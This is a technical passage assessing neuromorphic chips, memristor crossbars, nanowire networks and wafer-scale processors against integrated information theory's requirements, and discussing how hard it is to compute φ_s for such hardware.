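Schmidt and colleagues' largest demonstration had 19,000 neurons and 1.4 million synapses on 230 of the chips. In 2023 they described it as the largest spiking network yet run with analog components and individual synapses. It was a chain of 190 groups, which a pulse of activity crossed in 60 microseconds. Excitatory neurons in each group drove the next group, while inhibitory neurons acted only on excitatory neurons in their own group. No connections ran backwards, so even if every neuron had counted as a unit and the lines as background, no set of two or more neurons would have had a φ_s above zero.

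### Variation is not noise

Analog circuits of the same design differ from one another, and engineers call these differences "fixed-pattern noise". The differences make the copy of the brain less accurate, but they are not noise in the sense that matters to IIT. A neuron whose threshold is 5% too high has the same threshold on every update, so the error gives it no extra possible next states.

BrainScaleS-1 stores its neuron settings as charge on isolated transistor gates, and these settings vary slightly each time they are rewritten. Schmidt and colleagues calibrate the circuits to compensate, although thermal noise also limits the calibration, and they excluded 14.6% of the neurons on a typical wafer. The settings stay fixed during a run, so IIT would not count their variation as noise, but it does count thermal noise, which can change what a neuron does from one update to the next.

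The revised φ_s requires a balance between differentiation, which noise increases, and specification, which too much noise destroys. With one thermal error per 20,000 updates, the rate assumed earlier for a silicon neuron, the upper limits on the two quantities meet at about 14 ibits in a network of about 191,000 units, almost exactly the number of neurons on a wafer. The match is a coincidence, and the wafer's real error rate may differ considerably, but the calculation suggests that analog noise suits a network of this size far better than one with billions of neurons.

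### BrainScaleS-2

In *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022) describe the successor chip as a physical replica of a simplified brain. They write that "no differential equation gets solved" while it runs. Its voltages and currents follow the neuron equations directly, about a thousand times faster than in biology. Each of the chip's 512 neuron circuits receives current from a column of 256 synapses.

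Learning on the BrainScaleS-2 chip is partly digital. BrainScaleS-1 had only a fixed learning rule based on spike timing, which *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) calls that system's main shortcoming. In BrainScaleS-2, an analog sensor in each synapse measures how closely the spikes on its two sides coincide. Converters turn the measurements into numbers, one row of synapses at a time, and a processor calculates new weights and writes them back. The chip has two such processors, each handling half the synapses.

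The processor creates another loop between neurons, because it lets A's spikes change B's synapses. It serves every neuron in its half of the chip, so it can't belong to any one of them. If the weights change slowly compared with a single update, the processor's effect on φ_s is probably small. Users can also run the chip with learning switched off.

Connections between chips are a greater problem. In Ilmberger and Schemmel's *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025), a spike travelling from one chip to another passes through three reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). The first looks up the spike's label in a table and forwards it to a central FPGA, the Aggregator. The Aggregator broadcasts it, and a third FPGA translates the label for the receiving chip. A shared 50 MHz reference clock synchronizes all the FPGAs.

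A spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips, or about a millisecond of emulated time, which is short enough for many network models. But every loop between neurons on different chips passes through the same Aggregator. A full rack case of 24 chips has about 12,000 neurons. Ilmberger and Schemmel expect to connect at least 120 chips, with more than 61,000 neurons, by adding a second layer of routing.

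The newer system is therefore a weaker candidate than the old wafer in this respect, despite its better neuron circuits. In 2020 its developers planned to extend it to several hundred wafers, but Vogginger and Mayr report that it has not reached one. Heinemann and Schemmel's design, which has so far only been simulated, would replace the FPGAs with small routing chips. Each link would send spikes before other data, and the system would not resend spikes lost to congestion or errors. Each link would still carry spikes for every neuron on a chip.

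### Neurogrid and DYNAP-SE2

Two other systems add analog links between neighbouring neurons. Neurogrid, from Kwabena Boahen's laboratory at Stanford, has just over a million analog neurons on 16 chips. According to the laboratory's own description, Stanford University's *Neurogrid*, neighbouring cortical neurons receive input from largely the same axons, so the machine delivers a spike to one spot and lets the resulting current spread through local wires to the neurons around it. When the current spreads over a radius of six neurons, one stored connection produces about a hundred synapses, so 60 million stored connections can produce six billion synapses.

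These wires only spread input that has already arrived, so they aren't the direct connections that IIT requires, even though they look like them. When neuron A fires, its spike goes to a digital router, which looks up the destination in memory before current spreads around neuron B. A spike from B back to A has to take the same kind of route.

According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*, Neurogrid also shares its synapses, with one circuit handling spikes from different sources. The circuit's current then spreads to several neurons, so it can't be assigned to a single sender or receiver. Treating a patch of neighbouring neurons as one unit wouldn't solve this, because the patches overlap.

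A tree of links joins the 16 chips, and all spikes between the two halves of the machine must pass through the top of the tree. This is a difficulty because half a million neurons depend on the same link. Congestion is unlikely to matter much, since each link can carry 80 million spikes a second, about 150 for each neuron in half the machine.

DYNAP-SE2, from researchers in Zurich, is much smaller, with 1,024 analog neurons that run at the speed of living ones. Richter, Wu and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *DYNAP-SE2* that every neuron and synapse has a dedicated circuit, and the routing has no clock. When a spike reaches one of the chip's four cores, that core broadcasts an 11-bit tag to all 16,384 of its synapses, and those with a matching tag respond. If two neurons send the same tag to a core, its synapses respond to both in the same way.

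When the analog neuron circuit fires, it sends a request to an encoder and begins to reset only after the encoder acknowledges it. Other neurons use the same encoder, so part of each neuron's cycle depends on a shared component. The two-way signals also create feedback between the encoder and the neurons. An IIT analysis might find a complex centred on the encoder, with a structure quite unlike that of the emulated network.

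DYNAP-SE2 has an optional grid of resistors that spreads incoming current between neighbours, much as Neurogrid does. In Richter and colleagues' test, input to one neuron also raised the voltage of the neurons beside it. Here too, a neuron's own spike has to go through the router to reach the grid.

All four systems convert a spike into a digital address when it leaves the neuron and back into a current at the synapse. The table compares what happens between these two conversions.

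| System | Synapse | Spike routing | Learning or adaptation | Shared part of a loop between two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 | Analog current, 4-bit weight | Digital lines with fixed routes | Fixed spike-timing rule | An encoder and line for up to 64 neurons |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analog current, 6-bit weight | Digital router, with FPGAs between chips | Analog sensors and digital processors | The router, and the Aggregator between chips |
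| Neurogrid | Analog, with many senders per circuit | Digital tree, then analog spread | Software sets the stored connections | Routers and synapse circuits |
| DYNAP-SE2 | Analog current, 4-bit weight | Digital, without a clock | Analog short-term depression and gain control | Encoder, router and broadcast within a core |

### How a memristor crossbar adds

A crossbar of memristors could remove the addresses altogether. The memristor at each crossing lets through a current equal to its conductance G, the inverse of its resistance, multiplied by the sender's voltage V. Receiver j therefore gets the sum:

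I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + … + G_nj × V_n

Suppose three memristors on a vertical wire have conductances of 10, 20 and 50 microsiemens. If the first and third senders apply 0.2 volts and the second applies nothing, the receiver gets 2 + 0 + 10 = 12 microamps. The currents add in one step, so a thousand inputs take hardly longer than three. Each memristor connects one sender to one receiver, as a synapse does, which makes a crossbar the closest electronic equivalent of dense direct wiring.

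In AI accelerators, most crossbars work in one direction only. Digital-to-analog converters at one edge apply the inputs, and analog-to-digital converters at another edge read the sums. Several columns often share a converter, because converters take up much more room than memristors. Digital logic then applies the neuron's response rule, stores the result and passes it to the crossbar that holds the next layer. Unlike the synapses, which are physical devices, the neurons are represented only as numbers. Any loops in the network run through the converters and the memory.

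Designing for accurate sums also removes feedback that the devices would otherwise provide. Current through a memristor depends on the voltages at both of its ends, so a receiver could in principle affect its senders. Engineers prevent this by using strong drivers to fix the voltages of the horizontal wires and amplifiers to hold the vertical wires at a constant voltage, which makes the circuit almost perfectly one-way.

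Stray currents cause further trouble when some wires are left unconnected. In a crossbar with two wires in each direction, current can bypass the memristor being read and flow through the other three instead. If the target has a resistance of 1 megohm and the others have 10 kilohms each, the detour carries 33 times as much current as the target. A transistor at every crossing can block such detours, but it takes up space. In an emulation, an unblocked detour would act as a synapse that the brain doesn't have.

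Wire resistance limits the size of the array. The crossbar suggested earlier for emulating the cortex has 10,000 wires in each direction. Suppose its memristors were 1 megohm each, with 1 ohm of wire between crossings. If all the senders applied 0.2 volts at once, the formula would imply a voltage drop of about 10 volts along each vertical wire, 50 times the input. In practice, the distant memristors would contribute very little. If only 1% of the senders were active, the drop would still be about 0.1 volts, half the input. Engineers therefore usually build smaller arrays and connect them digitally.

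*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* points out that real memristors only approximate the ideal component that theorists first described. They vary from device to device, and their conductances can drift after programming. This drift would slowly change the emulated person's synapses, but random fluctuations in a device's current could supply noise within the system.

### Neurons made from memristors

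Some memristors can serve as neurons instead of synapses. In one common type, a voltage drives silver ions across a thin insulating gap until they form a conducting thread. The resistance drops sharply, a spike of current passes through, and the thread then dissolves by itself. Engineers at the University of Southern California reported a neuron of this kind in 2025, built from one memristor, one transistor and one resistor. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported another that year, which uses bacterial protein nanowires and works at about a tenth of a volt, close to the voltages in living neurons.

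Such a neuron has a natural loop, in which the voltage and the silver thread change each other. Because it has so few components, it has fewer small internal circuits that might be more integrated than the neuron as a whole, which is a serious risk in a conventional silicon neuron. The thread forms at a slightly different, random moment each time, and this directly affects when the neuron fires.

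*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 2020 device even closer to biology, in which Keene and colleagues connected an organic artificial synapse to living cells that release dopamine. The dopamine changed the strength of the synapse. This partly meets the dopamine criterion for duplicating a brain, though IIT doesn't require dopamine.

Memristive neurons are components, and whether a network of them meets integrated information theory's requirements also depends on how they are connected. If a digital router connects a million of them, their feedback loops pass through shared routing hardware, as they do in DYNAP-SE2.

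### Nanowire networks

Researchers make self-assembled nanowire networks by spreading thousands of coated metal wires, often silver, over a surface, where they land in a random tangle. Each junction between two wires can act as a memristor. Electrodes at the edges apply voltages and measure the response, and researchers usually train a program on an ordinary computer to interpret the measurements.

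In such a network, feedback comes from the physics of the circuit. Suppose 1 volt is applied across two junctions in series, each with a resistance of 1 megohm, so that each has 0.5 volts across it. If one switches to 10 kilohms, the voltage across the other rises to 0.99 volts, which may make it switch too. Either junction can affect the other in this way, so the two form a loop with no clock, router or converter between them.

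A network of this kind could plausibly contain a sizable complex, but it would be a poor brain emulation because nobody can place its wires to match the connections in a particular brain. According to IIT, it might have an experience unrelated to any person's.

Researchers at the University of Sydney and elsewhere have measured the flow of information in simulated nanowire networks. One of their measures, transfer entropy, is how much one part's past helps to predict another part's next state, beyond what the second part's own past already predicts. It is only a proxy for IIT's φ_s, and either can be zero when the other is positive. If both units of a perfect copying loop stay ON, the transfer entropy is zero because nothing changes, but the 2023 rules give the loop a φ_s of 2 ibits. In the noisy one-way pair, where B copies A, the transfer entropy is above zero and φ_s is zero.

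### Two meanings of "wafer-scale"

The American company Cerebras also leaves its wafers uncut, but it fills them with digital processors. Its WSE-3, from 2024, has 900,000 cores, each with its own memory and a router that connects it to its neighbours. A clock drives the logic, and the cores run ordinary AI programs.

Both kinds of wafer are kept whole because wires between chips on a wafer can be shorter and far more numerous than wires between separate packages. BrainScaleS-1 has about 160,000 connections across the borders of its chips. No wafer of that size is free of manufacturing faults, so both designs have to work around them.

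On BrainScaleS-1 a neuron is a circuit, whereas on Cerebras's WSE-3 it would be a set of numbers. Emulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex on one WSE-3 would require each core to handle nearly 18,000 of them. The wafer's 44 gigabytes of memory would allow less than three bytes per neuron, with nothing left for synapses. More wafers would provide enough memory, but each core would still update many neurons in turn.

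Sharing a piece of silicon does not in itself increase integration. If engineers cut a wafer into chips and reconnected them with equally fast private wires, the TPM and φ_s would stay the same. If they left the wafer whole but ran a separate network on each chip, no complex would include neurons from more than one network.

### The closest candidates

The table applies the same five requirements used for the digital chips. The last row describes a hypothetical machine for emulating the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*.

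| System | Dedicated circuits | Direct physical connections | Physical feedback | No dominating shared path or clock | Noise within the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 | Yes | Partly: fixed digital lines | Yes, if the network has loops | Partly: up to 64 neurons per line | Yes |
| BrainScaleS-2, several chips | Yes | No | Partly | No: Aggregator and reference clock | Yes |
| Neurogrid | Neurons only | Partly: local spread of input | Partly | No: tree of routers | Yes |
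| DYNAP-SE2 | Yes | Partly: local spread of input | Partly | No: shared router, but no clock | Yes |
| Memristor AI accelerator | Synapses only | Within a layer | Only through digital parts | No: converters and clock | Some |
| Nanowire network | No identifiable neurons | Yes, but random | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | Partly | No: routers and clock | Very little |
| Worm crossbar (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

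Of the systems built to emulate chosen neural networks, BrainScaleS-1 comes closest to meeting all five requirements, and it might meet them with one neuron on each line. The worm's 302 neurons would fit on 38 BrainScaleS-1 chips. They have about 22 synapses each, so the eight neurons on a chip would receive input from fewer than 180 neurons on average, within the limit of 224. Chips with the best-connected neurons might exceed that limit, and the sparse switches could lose other connections. The wafer's lines also carry only spikes, whereas most of the worm's neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage.

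A single crossbar would avoid both the lines and the addresses. It would need 302 wires in each direction and 91,204 crossings. An analog neuron at the end of each vertical wire would drive one horizontal wire. With the same resistances as before, the voltage drop along a wire would be at most about 9 millivolts, less than 5% of the input. The crossbar could also carry gradual voltages.

Engineers would need to adjust the noise on either machine. At one error per 20,000 updates, 302 neurons would have a differentiation of only about 0.02 ibits. An error rate of about 1.3% per neuron would give the best balance and raise the upper limit on φ_s to about 5.7 ibits. Memristive neurons might reach that rate without an added noise source. Both machines would still need neuron circuits that IIT counts as single units, and engineers would have to know how each of the worm's neurons responds to its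 inputs.

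## Calculating integrated information for a neuromorphic chip

Every verdict so far on a real chip has been inferred from its design. A calculation would start from the chip's transition probability matrix (TPM) and search for the set of units with the highest φ_s. That search is infeasible even for the hypothetical worm crossbar. Engineers could write its TPM as 302 response rules, one for each neuron, but those rules cover about 8 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. In April 2026, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues wrote that nobody had computed IIT's measures for any real physical system, or even for a realistic model of one.

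### The size of the search

For n two-state units in one present state, an analyst has to score 2ⁿ possible effect states and 2ⁿ possible cause states, try every cut, and then repeat all of this for every smaller set of units and at every valid grain.

At a fixed grain, checking cuts soon takes up most of the search for the complex as units are added. In *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, Tanabe (2026) counted the distinct cuts for systems of up to eight units. The last column below uses those counts to total the cuts across all sets of two or more units.

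| Units | Possible states | Cuts of the full set | Cuts of all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 150 | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 7,896 | 16,997 |
| 8 | 256 | 510,313 | 1,297,737 |

A full set of eight units has about eight times as many cuts as a full set of seven, and this ratio is still rising. Even if the ratio stayed at eight for each added unit, the worm's 302 neurons would have more than 10²⁷⁰ cuts.

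The table assumes that the analyst already knows the units. If not, the analyst must also search over grains, which adds far more work. The nine-element yeast model, for example, has 124,176 macro systems. Unfolding the complex takes still more work. In a complex of eight units, each of the 255 subsets might have its cause in any of 255 sets of units, and its effect in any of the same 255. That makes 130,050 combinations, most of them with several cuts to test. The relations are easier because a formula that Mayeux takes from Zaeemzadeh and Tononi gives their total integrated information without listing them all.

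Researchers usually do these calculations with PyPhi, a free Python package that serves as the theory's reference implementation. Its developers introduced it in *PyPhi* (2018). One of them, William Mayner (2023), in the dissertation *Integrated Information Theory*, puts the practical limit at about 10 to 12 units. In the worst case, the running time grows as n × 103ⁿ, so three more units make the calculation over a million times longer. (The 2018 paper gave n × 53ⁿ, which Mayner corrected.)

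Mayner timed the 2014 version of the calculation on rings of noisy majority gates, using 32 processor cores. Three gates took about a second, five took 16 seconds and seven took 2.75 hours. If the time kept growing at the rate it did between five and seven gates, ten gates would take nearly five years. The calculation can be much faster for other networks, because the PyPhi software skips any set of units in which some unit can't influence all the others, directly or indirectly. In 2023, users also had to choose the right grain before running PyPhi, and a module for comparing grains was still in development.

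A mathematical proof can sometimes go beyond this limit. One proof covers Mayeux's rings of every permitted size, because every gate follows the same rule and has the same pattern of connections. An emulated brain would not have this regularity.

### A plan to analyse a neuromorphic model

In November 2025, Marshall and colleagues set out a plan to extend their work on the 117-unit computer to other hardware. They would start with a model of a neuromorphic computer, program it to behave like a small target system, find the complexes in both and compare their cause-effect structures. They mention BrainScaleS as a practical platform for such simulations. They would also build chance into the target and the computer, and tune the computer until its coarse-grained behaviour matched the target's.

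Engineers know a machine's architecture and update rules, so an analyst can derive its TPM from them instead of setting and observing every part, as a brain would require. The search is harder than deriving the TPM.

Marshall and colleagues point out that the bottlenecks of an ordinary computer make this search easier, as they did for the 117-unit computer. They write that neuromorphic hardware lacks such bottlenecks and so needs the full calculation. The machines most likely to contain a large complex are therefore the hardest to analyse. This applies to directly wired networks, but most existing neuromorphic chips have routers or shared encoders, which are also bottlenecks. These may make the chips easier to analyse but less likely to meet the theory's criteria.

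Of the plan's three possible outcomes, only a rich structure that matches the target's would support the idea of a conscious emulation on such hardware. A rich but unrelated structure would mean that the neuromorphic design had produced integration without copying the target's structure. A computer with no meaningful structure would be no better than the 117-unit one.

To tell a match from an unrelated structure, Marshall and colleagues suggest trying every labelling of the units and keeping the one that makes the two structures most alike. The number of labellings grows from 24 for four units to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20, so this step needs shortcuts too.

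### Approximations and their errors

Marshall and colleagues propose two ways to shorten the search for φ_s. One is to examine only the states most likely to give a high value and use the pattern of connections to pick promising cuts. The other is to sample states and cuts at random, then report a range for φ_s or test whether it is zero. They would check both methods on small networks where the exact answer is known, and use those errors to estimate the errors in larger networks. They say earlier approximations lacked such a systematic check.

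The main danger of an approximation is that it can miss the cut that determines the result. PyPhi's "cut one" option tries only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest. For Mayner's seven-gate ring, this reduced the time from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes. Under the 2014 rules, the shortcut's result can be too high but never too low, because Φ was the smallest loss at any cut. The 2023 rules choose a cut by its relative loss and then report its absolute loss, so the result can be too high or too low. For Mayeux's rings with every gate ON, the shortcut would give a φ_s of 1 ibit, going by Mayeux's formulas, but the true value is at least 4.

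Small networks are not the only ones with known answers. Tanabe derived an exact formula for a one-way ring of n units, all ON, in which each unit copies the one before it with probability η:

φ_s = the smaller of 2 × ηⁿ × log₂(2η) and −n × log₂ η

The first expression is the loss at the least damaging cut, which always severs two of the ring's links. The second is the intrinsic differentiation, which limits φ_s under the 2025 revision. Researchers could therefore test an approximation on a ring of a thousand units, although one that passed might still fail on a less regular network.

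### Why proxies cannot replace φ_s

Other researchers have replaced φ_s with quantities that are easier to calculate. Three of them are well known:

- **Empirical phi** compares how well the present state of the whole system predicts another moment with how well its separate parts do, using the states that the system actually visits.
- **Decoding phi** measures how much information about the past is lost if someone reads the present state as though the parts were independent.
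- **Geometric phi** measures how far the system's behaviour is from that of the most similar model without influences between its parts.

All three measures are zero when the parts are disconnected, as measures of integration should be. But according to Marshall and colleagues, nobody has systematically validated them against φ_s, so they can't reliably test IIT.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues object to calling such measures approximations. An approximation has a known maximum error, whereas a proxy is only expected to rise and fall with the quantity of interest, as a country's economic output does with its standard of living. It is doubtful that these measures do even that. Barrett and colleagues cite a comparison on simple model systems in which different proxies often moved in opposite directions after the same change.

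Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, compared several measures on the internal models of simulated agents trained to avoid walls. The models had two, three or four two-state units. φ_s and the 2014 version of Φ correlated more closely with the current version of Φ than two simpler measures of information flow did. Larger models would have required too much computation to study.

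A more basic problem for emulations is that any proxy calculated from the simulated spikes gives the processor machine and the neuron machine the same score, because both go through the same spikes. The perturbational complexity index, a clinical measure of how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is, would also be the same for both, because the emulated brain would respond to an emulated pulse in the same way on either machine. To assess the hardware, researchers would have to apply a proxy to its physical parts, such as memory cells, routers and capacitors.

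### One target on three machines

Researchers could extend the plan by changing one feature of the hardware at a time. The target could be the four logic gates from the study of the 117-unit computer, with occasional errors added so that the revised φ_s is not zero. Three machines would imitate it:

- The wired machine has a dedicated circuit for each gate and a direct wire for each connection.
- The routed machine has the same four circuits, but they send their outputs through one shared router.
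- The core machine stores the four gates' states in memory, and a single core updates them in turn.

The researchers would first check that all three machines behave alike. They would set each machine to each of the target's 16 states and estimate the probability that each gate is ON after one full step. This gives 64 probabilities per machine, which must be the same for all three.

They would need to check all 16 states, as an example from Tanabe shows. In it, three units are all ON, and each copies one unit correctly 75% of the time. The probabilities of the next states are the same whether the three units form a ring or two copy each other and the third copies itself. But φ_s is 0.49 ibits for the ring and zero for the three units taken together in the other arrangement.

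Next, the researchers would write a TPM for each machine's physical parts, including the router, the memory and any counters. They would search for complexes at every grain using both versions of φ_s, then compare the resulting structures with the target's.

The wired machine is a control. It matches the target only if each circuit is a valid single unit and the four circuits together have a higher φ_s than any overlapping set, including sets of their own parts. The four units' TPM must also equal the target's when the analyst gives equal weight to each circuit's hidden states. If the wired machine failed to match the target, the analyst would learn little about routers from the routed machine's failure.

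In the routed machine, the four circuits alone cannot be the units, because the router carries signals for all of them and IIT does not allow units to share parts. An analyst would have to calculate what the complex is instead. It might be a loop inside one circuit, or the four circuits with the router as a fifth unit. The five-unit complex could have a rich structure, but that structure would differ from the target's.

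The researchers should then repeat the search without the rule. If the four circuits now formed a complex that matched the target, the rule alone would have caused the failure. If they still didn't, the bottleneck would be enough to prevent a match. Many verdicts on neuromorphic chips depend on which of these is true.

The core machine could match the target only if the core and its memory contained four separate units, and the rules for units suggest that there are none. The researchers would have to find the largest complex at each stage of the core's cycle, since different parts affect one another at different stages. They should also load a second target with a different causal structure. If the machine's complexes stayed much the same, as those of the 117-unit computer did, they would reflect the hardware rather than the gates it was simulating.

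Even this test would strain current methods. If each circuit in the wired machine had only four parts, the machine would have 16 units and 65,536 states, which is beyond PyPhi's practical limit. A simple core machine needs four memory cells for the present states, four for the new ones and two to track which unit to update next, making ten units before the engineers add any logic. The researchers could treat each gate's circuit as indivisible, but then they would be assuming that the wired machine matches the target.

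### Does φ_s have a definite value?

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues argue that most physical systems have no correct value of integrated information. They rely on Barrett and Mediano's objection that, at some grains, a system's next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one. They conclude that the theory's calculation gives no result for a brain, and they note that nobody has investigated how to search all the possible grains.

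They also reject Kleiner and Tull's suggested fix, which would use whole future trajectories instead of only the next state. The calculation would still need to predict one part of the system without knowing another part's state, and when the system has memory, assigning probabilities to that other part's present state is not enough to make the prediction. They think the only solution may be to measure the structure of the present state alone, though this would give causes and effects a smaller role in the theory.

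The best reply is that a digital chip can avoid the problem. The present state of all its bits, together with its inputs, fixes the probabilities of the next state, so at that level earlier states make no further difference. Mayner restricts PyPhi to systems of this kind, with transition probability matrices derived from interventions rather than from recordings such as brain waves. At coarser grains, averaging over the chip's finite number of hidden states again gives definite probabilities. Mayeux also wrote IIT's 2023 definitions in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and proved results from them, which would have been impossible if the definitions were hopelessly vague.

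The reply has limits. When several causes or effects tie, Φ can depend on which one the analyst picks, and Mayeux had to adopt a convention of taking the highest value. Mayeux's proof also treats the gates as the units and doesn't compare grains. Most importantly, the reply covers digital chips better than BrainScaleS, which has continuous voltages, and doesn't cover the brain. If φ_s is undefined for the brain, nobody can check an emulation by comparing its φ_s with the brain's. Engineers would instead have to copy the brain's causal structure closely enough that any repaired version of the theory would give the same result for the copy and the original.

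Even where φ_s is well defined, it can be very sensitive to small errors. He and colleagues examined 400 random networks and found 849 places where a tiny change in the probabilities makes φ_s jump, nearly always by 25% or more, because a different cut becomes the least damaging one. In one network of four units, an arbitrarily small loss of reliability in a single unit lowers φ_s from 1.13 bits to 0.33. The full cause-effect structure hardly changes, but a jump in φ_s could affect which set of units counts as the complex. An analog chip's circuits always differ slightly from their design, so a φ_s calculated from the design could be far from the value for the finished chip.

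He and colleagues recommend testing whether φ_s is above a chosen threshold instead of estimating its exact value. For one small network whose wiring they assumed to be known, about 53,000 trials were enough to establish that φ_s was above 1.004 bits. Experimenters also need access to every unit. In a four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, the same data could fit a wide range of φ_s values. For one such network, a valid 95% confidence interval had to be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, no matter how many trials the experimenters ran. The highest possible φ_s for four units is only 1.21 bits.
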